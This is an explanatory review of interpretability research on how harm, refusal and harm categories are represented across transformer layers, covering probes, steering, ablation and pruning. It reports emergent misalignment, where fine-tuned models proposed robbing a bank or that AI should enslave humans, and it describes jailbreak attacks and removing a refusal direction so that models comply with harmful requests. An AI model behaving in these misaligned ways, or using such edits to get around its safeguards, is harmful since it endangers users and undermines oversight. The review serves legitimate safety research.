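# Harmful concepts across the layers of transformers: general and domain-specific representations

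## The question and the tools for reading a model layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Nearly all such models are transformers, which process text through a series of similarly built layers. Anyone who has a model's weights can record what each layer computes and alter it while the model runs. Researchers have used this access to study whether models represent different kinds of harm, such as a request for malware, a racist post and a fake invoice, in similar ways, and at which layers. If a model represents all harm alike at some layer, a developer who wants to catch harmful requests by using what the layers compute could manage with one detector. Otherwise, the developer would need several.

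### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each layer then adds to this vector twice. Its attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what has gathered at each position. If h(l) is the vector at one position when it enters layer l, then

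h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

The MLP takes the vector as input after the attention output has been added to it. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each block, as does *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It does no computation itself. Layers read from it and add to it, so at any depth it is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have written. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, for instance by writing its negative. A broad harm signal that appears in the middle layers would therefore still be there in the final layer by default, and anyone who claims that it "divides" into specific signals has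 to show that these have replaced it or taken over its function. Elhage and colleagues also point out that single entries of the vector have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions rather than in single entries.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary. (Applying that matrix to an earlier layer's vector gives the logit lens.)

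Models differ in how many layers they have, so layer numbers are hard to compare between them. Relative depth, a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers, puts measurements from different models on one scale. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) studies harm signals across languages in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 28 layers and Aya-Expanse-8B with 32. Layer 14 is at 50 per cent depth in the first and 44 per cent in the second. Layers at the same relative depth do not necessarily have the same function.

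### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the middle layers of a model represent harm in a general form shared across many domains, and that later layers divide it into domain-specific forms such as fraud, malware or bad medical advice.

Findings about depth in general make this idea plausible. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in small models, and proposed that models process text in four stages. The earliest layers join tokens into words and names. The next layers build increasingly abstract features but make little progress towards predicting the next word. From about halfway, the model turns those features into candidate next tokens, and the last layers sharpen the choice. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports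 that on nearly every task in a benchmark of text representations, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Neither work deals with harm, so the rest is inference. If the middle layers build abstract features, one of them could be "this would hurt someone". If the upper half prepares the output words, the vectors for ransomware and a forged prescription should move apart there, because the two topics need different words. This inference has two weak points. First, the words of a prompt often reveal its domain, so some domain-specific information is present before any layer runs. Second, a model that is about to refuse can use the same apology for every topic, so its late layers might pull the categories together instead.

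### Four senses of harm

In this literature, "harm" refers to at least four things, which may be at different depths or depend on different parts of a model.

Harm recognition is internal information that a request or text is harmful, whatever the model then does. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined harmful instructions that models had wrongly accepted. At the last token of the instruction, the vectors for these accepted instructions still tended to lie closer to those of refused harmful instructions than to those of harmless ones, so the models had information about the harm even though they complied.

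Refusal means both the act of declining a request and the internal signal that drives it. A model can refuse a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process.

Harmful generation means producing usable harmful text, such as working malicious code, in answer to a request. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) isolated this ability by setting a tiny share of a model's weights to zero. The altered models largely lost the ability to write harmful answers, even under attacks that normally get past refusal.

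A misaligned disposition is a tendency to give malicious or harmful answers even to harmless prompts. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained a model on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

A finding about one of these does not carry over to another, because experimenters can change them separately. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added a direction specific to hate, harassment and violence to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it read harmless instructions. The model judged 60.6 percentage points more of the instructions harmful, yet refused only 1.0 per cent of them. With a direction for illegal activity, it judged only 5.1 points more of them harmful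 but refused 7.1 per cent. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned could no longer produce much harmful text but still recognised harmful requests, refused them and explained their risks.

Understanding harm and producing it can also happen at different depths. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) traces the understanding of harm in a prompt to early layers and the production of harmful text to late ones. Two claims that place harm at different depths in the same model can therefore both be true if one is about understanding and the other is about production.

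Willingness to answer is also distinct from malice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o trained to answer every query. The model scored 7 per cent on the paper's measure of misalignment, all from a few narrow areas, and showed no general ill will.

### Emergent misalignment

The car-maintenance model is a case of emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrowly harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to the press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the new model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned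 answers to unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers proposed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational framing, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause it. Wang and colleagues later got the same result from wrong advice in eight other domains, including health, law and personal finance. Similar broad behaviour after so many kinds of narrow training suggests that a shared component exists somewhere in the model, but the behaviour alone doesn't show which layers it is in.

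### The tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from recorded activations. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the recorded vector, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training one probe per layer yields a curve of how readable the property is at each depth. What the curve means depends on the comparison. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, each against harmless prompts. A probe of this sort for employment scams learns what separates scams from ordinary requests, and nothing in its training forces it to tell scams from weapons. To find out where category identity becomes readable, one has to train on harmful prompts with their categories as labels. The choice of harmless prompts matters too. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What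 Easy Negatives Hide*, harm was most readable in early-to-middle layers when the harmless prompts were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, and substantially later when they were hard. Zhang and colleagues add the standard caution that high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information.

A difference-of-means direction needs no training. One averages the activations over harmful prompts, does the same for harmless prompts, and subtracts:

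v = mean(h, harmful) − mean(h, harmless)

Park and colleagues built theirs from closely matched pairs, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. Pooling pairs from all categories gives the general harm direction g, and pairs from a single category c give a category vector v_c. Subtracting from v_c its part along g leaves the category residual:

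r_c = v_c − (v_c · ĝ) ĝ

where ĝ is g scaled to length one.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For example, if g lies along (1, 0) and v_c is (3, 4), their cosine similarity is 0.6 and the category residual is (0, 4). These comparisons are safest within one layer. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), a direction for self-harm from an early layer did not transfer to late layers. A low similarity between layers may therefore mean that the layers encode the same concept differently.

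Models appear to store more concepts than the stream has dimensions, by giving them nearly but not quite perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to unpack this. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

a = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ|a_j|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, so that each activation is rebuilt as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction whose strength varies from input to input. Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and found, among others, persona features, which represent types of character. Zhang and colleagues describe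 two drawbacks that are relevant here. First, researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so features at different depths are not automatically matched. Second, broad, frequent features can crowd out rare, specific ones during training, which could make a layer look more general than it is.

Steering tests whether a direction has any effect. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

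h → h + αv

Ablation does the opposite and removes the component of h along v. A change in behaviour is causal evidence, which probes and cosines do not provide. But the edit to h passes through every later layer, so success at layer 12 shows that later layers can use the direction from there on, not that the concept forms at layer 12.

Pruning acts on the weights. Orgad and colleagues score each weight W by

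I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative log-probability of a harmful response. The score estimates what would happen to L if the weight were zero, and a negative score marks a weight that helps to produce the response. They zero the weights that matter most in this sense, except those that benign text also needs. About 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the parameters is enough, or some 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. Orgad and colleagues claim only that these weights are necessary: a model that keeps them and loses the rest collapses.

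### What the hypothesis predicts

With these tools the hypothesis becomes four predictions.

1. Overlap between harm categories, for instance the cosine similarity of their category vectors, rises to a peak at intermediate depth and then falls.
2. Category identity becomes readable only at later layers than harm itself.
3. SAE features in late layers respond to one domain each, while those in the middle respond to many.
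4. Steering or ablation at a middle layer changes behaviour in all domains, and at a late layer in only one.

Taken literally, the second prediction is likely to fail, because a probe at the first layer can detect the word "ransomware". A fair test needs prompts whose vocabulary does not reveal their domain. The fourth prediction is the most informative because it concerns what the model uses, but its results can be misread. Intervening on refusal in a late layer may well affect every domain at once, even if the model's representation of harm split by domain much earlier.

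### Three rival accounts

Specific forms could instead merge into a general one. Early layers would pick up drugs or phishing from the wording, and later layers would combine these into a common signal. Some recent results tentatively support this. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) measured harm-related SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four categories of request. Layer 3 responded weakly and uniformly, layer 7 strongly to drugs and phishing, and layer 15 to several categories at once. However, all the measured layers are in the lower half of the 32-layer model, so the signal could still divide later. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the average projection of harmful prompts onto a harm direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, which is hard to reconcile with a general signal that gives way to specific ones. Park and colleagues provide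 the most direct evidence. They injected category residuals at one layer at a time, orthogonal to the general harm direction at that layer. Most of these residuals increased the activations' alignment with general harm at later layers more than random directions did.

Shared and specific parts might instead coexist at every depth, with no order between them. This is the natural default because the residual stream is additive. Any category vector can be split into a general part and a residual at any layer, so the account is informative only if both parts affect the model's behavior. Park and colleagues found that both do for some categories. Residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made all three of their models judge harmless instructions harmful, while several other residuals had almost no such effect and seem to carry little more than the topic. They added the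 residuals at every layer, so this test can't show whether the specific part matters more at some depths than at others.

On the remaining account, the general signal is part of how the model decides what to do, not a concept of harm. A model that declines malware, fraud and hate speech with the same apology needs some internal state that leads to the apology in each case. Researchers who compare refused prompts with answered ones will find that state and may mistake it for a representation of harm. Distinguishing the two requires harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues used such prompts and found that activations grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but by whether the model would accept or refuse at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. This is evidence against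 the decision account at the first position and for it at the second. Park and colleagues read their vectors at the first position, which supports interpreting them as representations of harm. But they kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal coincide throughout their data, and their general harm direction may partly reflect the coming refusal.

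## Probes for separate kinds of harm and what they share

Testing whether different kinds of harm overlap most in a model's middle layers requires a direction for each kind at every layer and a measure of their overlap. Shah and colleagues found that the directions for their 55 kinds of harm were almost parallel at nearly every layer. Much of this similarity could come from the harmless prompts they used for comparison.

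### Measuring overlap

Cosine similarity compares two directions at a time. For a larger set, one can collect the cosines in a Gram matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the cosine between directions i and j. For example, three unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.6 give a matrix with ones on the diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else.

The eigenvalues of this matrix show how the total squared length of the vectors, here 3, divides among perpendicular axes. They are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so one axis holds 2.2/3, or 73 per cent, of the total. If the three vectors were perpendicular, each axis would hold a third, and if they were identical, the first axis would hold everything. For n unit vectors with the same positive pairwise cosine c, the first axis holds a share of

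c + (1 − c)/n

Shah and colleagues report a related number, the effective rank. They stack the weight vectors of their probes into a matrix and compute its singular values σ, whose squares play the part of the eigenvalues above. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The three vectors in the example have an effective rank of 1 at τ = 0.7, 2 at τ = 0.8 and 3 at τ = 0.95, so a rank means little without its threshold. The formula also does not subtract the average vector first. Anything that all the directions have in common, for whatever reason, adds to the first axis.

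### Fifty-five directions

The 55 kinds of harm are the subcategories of CatQA, a dataset of harmful questions in 11 categories with five subcategories each. Fraud and deception, for example, includes phishing and counterfeiting. For each subcategory and each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shah and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate ten CatQA prompts from ten prompts in Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions. They used the activations at every token, so even a word like "the" was labeled harmful in a harmful question.

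Their main probes, which read each layer's attention output, had a mean test accuracy of 0.90, and none fell below 0.84. Accuracy dipped at layer 2 and otherwise varied little with depth or subcategory. The mean AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, was 0.97. Probes on the residual stream were about as accurate (0.89), but their mean AUROC was 0.88 and the lowest AUROC was 0.37, which is below chance. In a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, mean accuracy on the attention output was 0.89.

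These accuracies are based on very little text. With ten harmful and ten harmless prompts and a tenth of the data held back, splitting by prompt leaves only one prompt of each kind for testing, while splitting by token puts words from the same prompt into both the training and test data.

At τ = 0.95, the 55 weight vectors had an effective rank of 1 in every layer of Llama except the second-to-last. By the formula above, if the vectors were equally long and equally similar, their pairwise cosine would be about 0.95 or higher. In Qwen, the rank fell to 1 only at lower thresholds.

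The probes did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 probes into one detector by taking the highest score, and tested it on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and 100 school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65 for the attention output and 0.60 for the residual stream. Depth did matter here, at least in Llama, where detection of the HarmBench prompts was high in the intermediate layers and dropped at both ends. The five best layers lay between 34 and 75 per cent depth. On the residual stream, detection was generally low, with a peak somewhat before the middle. In Qwen, detection varied sharply from layer to layer, and one of the five best layers was layer 2, so the pattern may be specific to Llama.

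The probes also seem to have learned little about their own subcategories. Shah and colleagues listed the words in a set of web texts that selected probes scored highest. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". When the researchers clustered the 55 weight vectors, the clusters did not match CatQA's 11 categories at any layer. On the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the average was 0.0003 and the best layer reached 0.072. This is partly because the taxonomy puts weapons under illegal activity but weapon making under physical harm. Still, one would expect ransomware, spyware and trojans to fall in the same cluster.

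### The shared baseline

CatQA's subcategories range from child sexual exploitation to lobbying and retirement planning. Even if every question in them is harmful in some way, it would be surprising if a model represented them all as nearly the same harm. Shah and colleagues contrasted every subcategory with harmless text from Alpaca, so all 55 directions include whatever distinguishes CatQA as a whole from Alpaca. This is a simpler explanation for why the directions are similar.

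A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the average activations for two harm categories are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have nothing in common, and that the average for the harmless prompts is (0, 0, −1). Subtracting the harmless average gives the category vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity is

1 / (√2 · √2) = 0.5

All of this overlap comes from the baseline. If the harmless average lies further away, at (0, 0, −t), the cosine becomes t²/(1 + t²), which is 0.9 for t = 3 and about 0.95 for t = 4.4. Harmless prompts that differ enough from the harmful ones can therefore produce an effective rank of 1 at Shah and colleagues' threshold without any shared representation of harm. If each category had its own harmless prompts, with averages of (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0), the category vectors would be perpendicular. The example uses differences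 of means, but training a probe favours the same features, because any feature that separates all harmful prompts from Alpaca reduces the probe's error.

Such datasets can differ in trivial ways. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared Alpaca with AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, and this feature alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before measuring anything else.

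In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what probes learn from such contrasts. They trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from those in Alpaca or a similar dataset, then replaced the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these harmless versions correctly. For the versions made from AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent when the researchers also changed the phrasing. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to the training data.

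Another result from Wang, Wei and colleagues fits the idea that probes pick up the form of a request. Probes trained to distinguish ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca detected between 0 and 15 per cent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. AdvBench consists of direct instructions, as Alpaca mostly does, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify its prompts as harmless. When three of the models were asked directly whether prompts were harmful, their answers were correct at least 96 per cent of the time, so the models contained information that the probes did not read reliably.

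A direction from an unmatched contrast can still be useful. After removing the punctuation, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on AdvBench and Alpaca in 12 small models and tested them on harmful prompts from other benchmarks. The directions ranked these above the harmless prompts of XSTest, which superficially resemble harmful ones, with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes, however, wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts. The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the ranking, while a probe with a fixed cut-off makes errors when the scores shift on a new dataset. The benchmarks also differ in form, so Llorente-Saguer's AUROC may partly reflect phrasing.

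Park and colleagues avoided much of this problem by building pairs whose two halves share a topic and sentence form, with 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Llorente-Saguer matched their prompts.

Matching example pairs does not remove every shared difference. The harmless halves of Park and colleagues' pairs often contain approving words, such as a post "celebrating" an ethnic group, "healthy" ways to cope, or a "clean" invoice process. A direction derived from these pairs could partly represent tone. But it is very unlikely to represent the difference between a question and an instruction, and Park and colleagues still found category residuals with their own effects. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Both findings are hard to reconcile with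 a single direction for all kinds of harm.

### Changing the dominant direction

Shah and colleagues tested whether the first axis of their 55 weight vectors, which they call the dominant direction, affects what the models do. They intervened at the five layers that had done best on unfamiliar prompts. They gave Llama 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had a separate safety classifier judge the answers. They also measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

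| Model and ablation | Safe answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 89% | 55% |
| Llama, dominant direction | 91% | 60% |
| Llama, all 55 directions | 91% | 51% |
| Qwen, none | 92% | 61% |
| Qwen, dominant direction | 92% | 62% |
| Qwen, all 55 directions | 94% | 63% |

Ablating the dominant harm direction changed very little. The increase of two safe answers in a hundred could be chance, and the MMLU figures are probably noisy too, since there is no obvious reason why removing a harm direction should raise Llama's general knowledge score by five points. If the models relied on this direction to recognise harmful requests, removing it should have made their answers less safe.

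Steering had a much larger effect. Shah and colleagues replaced each activation x by

x' = |x| · (x − αv) / |x − αv|

where v is the dominant direction and α sets the strength. The rescaling keeps the activation at its original length. In Llama, moderate steering greatly reduced unsafe answers without a significant change in MMLU accuracy, and stronger steering eliminated them at a minor cost. In Qwen it reduced them without eliminating them. Against an automated attack that searches for prompts to get past a model's safeguards, steering lowered the success rate in Llama from 94 to 50 per cent, but in Qwen the attack always succeeded with or without it. Steering with directions from Llama's residual stream brought no consistent improvement.

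The dominant direction from the attention output can change behaviour, but the test does not show that it represents harm. The classifier counts both refusals and harmless answers as safe. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, so we cannot tell from the minus sign in the formula whether the steering moved activations towards the harmful prompts or away from them. Moving towards them could also make answers safer, since Zhao and colleagues found that pushing activations towards harm makes models refuse harmless instructions. Shah and colleagues also steered at five layers together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of different depths.

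### What remains after removing a direction

To find out whether each kind of harm has only one direction, Shah and colleagues removed the component of the activations along each probe's weight vector and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were almost as good. In Llama their mean accuracy was 0.87, with a minimum of 0.83 and a mean AUROC of 0.96. In Qwen mean accuracy stayed at 0.89, though mean AUROC fell to about 0.90 and the weakest probe scored 0.35. The new directions also resembled each other, but less closely than the original ones did. In Llama their effective rank was 1 at every layer for τ = 0.84, and at no layer for τ = 0.95.

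Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on four small instruction-tuned models and got a very different result. After he removed the harm direction and fitted a new one, the AUROC dropped from above 0.97 to an average of 0.598 or 0.780, depending on how the activations were read. He concluded that the signal is concentrated along one direction.

The two studies probably disagree mostly because they removed different things. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference of means, which leaves harmful and harmless prompts with the same average activation in the fitting data, so no linear score can be higher on average for one group than for the other. A large drop is nearly a mathematical consequence of that removal. Shah and colleagues removed a probe's weight vector, which need not lie along the difference of means, so much of that difference can remain. Their result therefore shows that the harmful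 and harmless prompts differ in more ways than one probe uses, but not that a model has a second, separate concept of employment scams.

Two directions can also be perpendicular without being independent. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that control refusal and showed that perpendicular ones can still influence each other's effects when researchers intervene on them. The paper studies refusal, but the same caution applies to the second set of harm directions.

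Even at a single layer, the direction depends on how the activations are extracted from the prompt. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the activation vector at the last token of the formatted input, and another from the maximum of each vector entry over all tokens of the prompt. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.3), yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. A cosine between two harm categories is therefore informative only if both directions were extracted the same way. Shah and colleagues' directions use every token, while Park and colleagues' use the last token of the instruction, so the two sets can't be compared directly.

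### Harm directions during training

Researchers have also tracked the overlap between harm categories during the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout the process. At each of 39 checkpoints, the researchers computed difference-of-means directions for seven categories, including violence, financial crime, hate speech and privacy violation, and a general harm direction from all seven together. The harmless prompts again came from Alpaca.

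The categories stayed distinct. Violence and non-violent crime were closest to the general direction throughout, often together with financial crime and drugs. Discrimination lay further off, hate speech tended to as well, and privacy was furthest away. These similarities changed sharply within the first few thousand training steps and then remained fairly stable for the rest of pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. (A general direction always overlaps with its own ingredients. Seven perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.38 with their average.)

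The largest single change in the directions came at the start of post-training, when developers train the model on examples of good answers. The directions for all categories shifted together, and those for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general direction. This arrangement largely persisted through the later stages. Directions from post-training checkpoints were much better at making the finished model refuse than those from pretraining. Llorente-Saguer compared base and instruction-tuned models and also found that post-training can turn the harm direction, by 17 to 39 degrees in three model families and by 73 degrees in Gemma-3.

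A more serious problem for the interpretation is that some of the grouping among the categories already existed at the first checkpoint, before Olmo had learned anything. The directions also separated harmful prompts from Alpaca with a high AUROC at that checkpoint. An untrained network has no concept of harm, so this early structure must come from the words and form of the prompts. When the researchers reworded the test prompts, early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. Later checkpoints did better on more carefully controlled tests, which suggests that the model learned something beyond these surface cues.

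All the directions came from layer 15, where the general direction worked best in the finished model. The Olmo results therefore describe how the categories relate over training only at that layer. They cannot show whether the categories separate in later layers, or whether training changes the layer at which they overlap most.

### What low rank says about depth

In Shah and colleagues' measurements, the effective rank does not rise in the upper half of the model, as it should if general harm gave way to specific harms there. The only exception at τ = 0.95 is the second-to-last layer, and the rank returns to 1 in the last layer. The clusters of weight vectors also do not come to resemble CatQA's categories in late layers. At first sight, these results are evidence against a division by domain.

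But effective rank is a poor test of that division. The first axis could hold 99 per cent of the total at one layer and 96 per cent at another, and the rank would be 1 at both. Even if the share were constant, a low rank would not mean that the model had lost the differences between categories. In the numerical example above, the averages for the two harm categories are √2 apart wherever the harmless average lies, so the categories are as easy to tell apart when the cosine between their vectors is 0.95 as when it is 0.5. Llama could therefore hold both general and specific information at every layer and still have the same effective ranks. The measurements also cover only the attention output, so they describe what each layer's attention block adds, not everything accumulated in the residual stream.

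One of Shah and colleagues' plots hints at a change with depth. Between layers 12 and 24, the employment-scam probes' scores for several words, such as "confidential" and "client", dipped and then rose. However, the researchers rescaled the scores within each layer, so the plot shows which words stood out at each depth, not how strongly the model represented employment scams there.

The flat accuracy curves are even less informative, because surface cues alone can produce them. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models. On familiar data, accuracy was 94 to 98 per cent at the first layer and above 99 per cent at the other two. On AdvBench, which was not in the training data, it was 23 to 33 per cent at the first layer, 32 to 46 per cent at the middle layer and 34 to 43 per cent at the last. Probes on the middle and last layers did somewhat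 better than those on the first, but none worked on AdvBench.

A stronger test would use matched pairs like Park and colleagues' and report, for every layer, the exact share of the first axis and how well a classifier can tell the harm categories apart. It would also need a control for the baseline, which could be done by contrasting only the harmless halves of each topic's pairs, such as the plan for growing tomatoes and the clean invoice process, with Alpaca. Harm cannot explain any overlap among the resulting directions, so only overlap beyond that amount would be evidence of a shared harm representation.

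## How the harm signal changes with depth and where it parts from refusal

Researchers have found that harmful prompts activate harm directions more strongly in deeper layers. This strength has to be measured separately from the similarity between the directions. Part of the increase may be the model's preparation to refuse, which makes the harm signal hard to measure on its own.

### The rise with depth

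In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted a separate harm direction at every layer, using harmful and harmless prompts from a dataset called WildGuardMix. Their method, linear discriminant analysis, starts from the difference of means and gives less weight to directions along which prompts with the same label already vary a lot:

v_l ∝ S_l⁻¹ (μ_l,harmful − μ_l,harmless)

Here μ is a group's average activation at layer l, and the matrix S_l describes the variation within the groups. A prompt's score at layer l is the cosine similarity between v_l and the activation at its last token.

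In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful prompts scored close to zero up to about layer 8. Their scores then rose steadily and exceeded about 0.4 in the late layers, while harmless prompts stayed near zero throughout. Mohammad and Bayazıt report the same shape for Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B, but give the figures of layer 8 and 0.4 only for Llama. The rise is steady on average but less regular for single prompts. In Llama, the score of a violent prompt rose at 81 per cent of the steps from one layer to the next, compared with 49 per cent for a harmless prompt.

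Scores rose earlier for some kinds of harm than for others. On average, they first passed a set threshold at layer 9 for violence, layer 11 for hate speech and cyberattacks, layer 13 for sexual content and layer 19 for social stereotypes. The order was the same in OLMo2. If the middle layers held one general representation of harm, we would expect the scores to pass the threshold at more similar depths. However, a single direction may simply fit stereotypes poorly, as Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest.

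Jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, passed the threshold at layer 7, while plain harmful requests passed it only at layer 14. A measure of recognised harm should detect the plain requests first. Jailbreak prompts are often long and oddly worded, so the directions in these early layers probably respond to their form.

### Whether refitting creates the rise

Fitting a new direction at each layer could produce much of this curve. The method always finds a direction along which the harmful prompts score higher on average than the harmless ones, at least in the training data. The direction at layer 30 need not represent the same thing as the one at layer 10.

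Suppose every activation has length 10 and harmless prompts score zero. At layer 10, harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by 1 unit along an axis for phrasing. At layer 30, they differ by 4 units along a perpendicular axis for refusal. Dividing by the activation length gives scores of 0.1 and 0.4, so a plot would show a single rising line even though no single signal had grown.

The rise is not guaranteed, since the best available separation could also shrink with depth. Mohammad and Bayazıt argue for it formally, but they assume that harmful and harmless prompts become easier to separate in later layers. They also show that directions fitted on different random parts of the data at the same layer have pairwise cosines above 0.97. This rules out noise as the source of the directions, but it does not show whether they keep their meaning from layer to layer.

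Another of their checks suggests that the harm directions matter less than the curve implies. They trained a small classifier on the shape of each prompt's curve and measured its F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms and is 100 for a perfect classifier. In Llama, the classifier scored 86.3 with the fitted directions and still scored 77.2 with random ones. It scored 80.4 with only the fitted directions from the first ten layers, where the harm scores are mostly close to zero.

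Using a single direction, say one fitted at layer 16, as a control at every layer would have the opposite bias, because the harm direction changes with depth. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, directions from neighbouring layers had average cosines between 0.76 and 0.92, while those from the first and last thirds of a model had cosines of only 0.14 to 0.38. A fixed direction would therefore score highest near the layer it came from, even if the model represented harm equally strongly at every layer. A better control would repeat the whole procedure for a harmless distinction, such as between questions about cooking and questions about travel. If the resulting curve rose in the same way, the rise would not be specific to harm.

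Hoffend (2025), a student who published his results in a forum post, avoided trained directions altogether. He wrote 300 sets of three prompts and ran them through Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each set contained a harmless question, a paraphrase of it and a harmful version without obvious trigger words. One harmless question was about making a loud bang for a theatre production, and its harmful version was about a device that could shatter windows in a crowded place. At each layer he computed

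s = d(harmless, harmful) − d(harmless, paraphrase)

where d is one minus the cosine similarity of two activations. For ordinary harmful prompts, s rose from about 0.002 in the first layer to a peak at layers 75 to 77. For jailbreak prompts it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51 per cent. Hoffend warns that this drop could come from their unusual format, since he had no harmless prompts in the same format.

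The rise in s with depth for ordinary prompts may also not be specific to harm. The paraphrases change a few words, while the harmful versions often change the topic and length of the question, so s might rise for any two questions that mean different things. To test this, the comparison would need a second harmless question that differs from the first as much as the harmful version does. Without one, it can't support Hoffend's conclusion that the model truly understands harm.

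Both studies also read activations at the end of the input, just before the model answers, so the growing signal could represent the coming refusal instead of the harm.

### The refusal direction and the harmfulness direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that refusal has its own direction. They computed it in several chat models as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers removed it at every layer, so the removal result does not show at which depth it matters. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction from one language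 also works in others.

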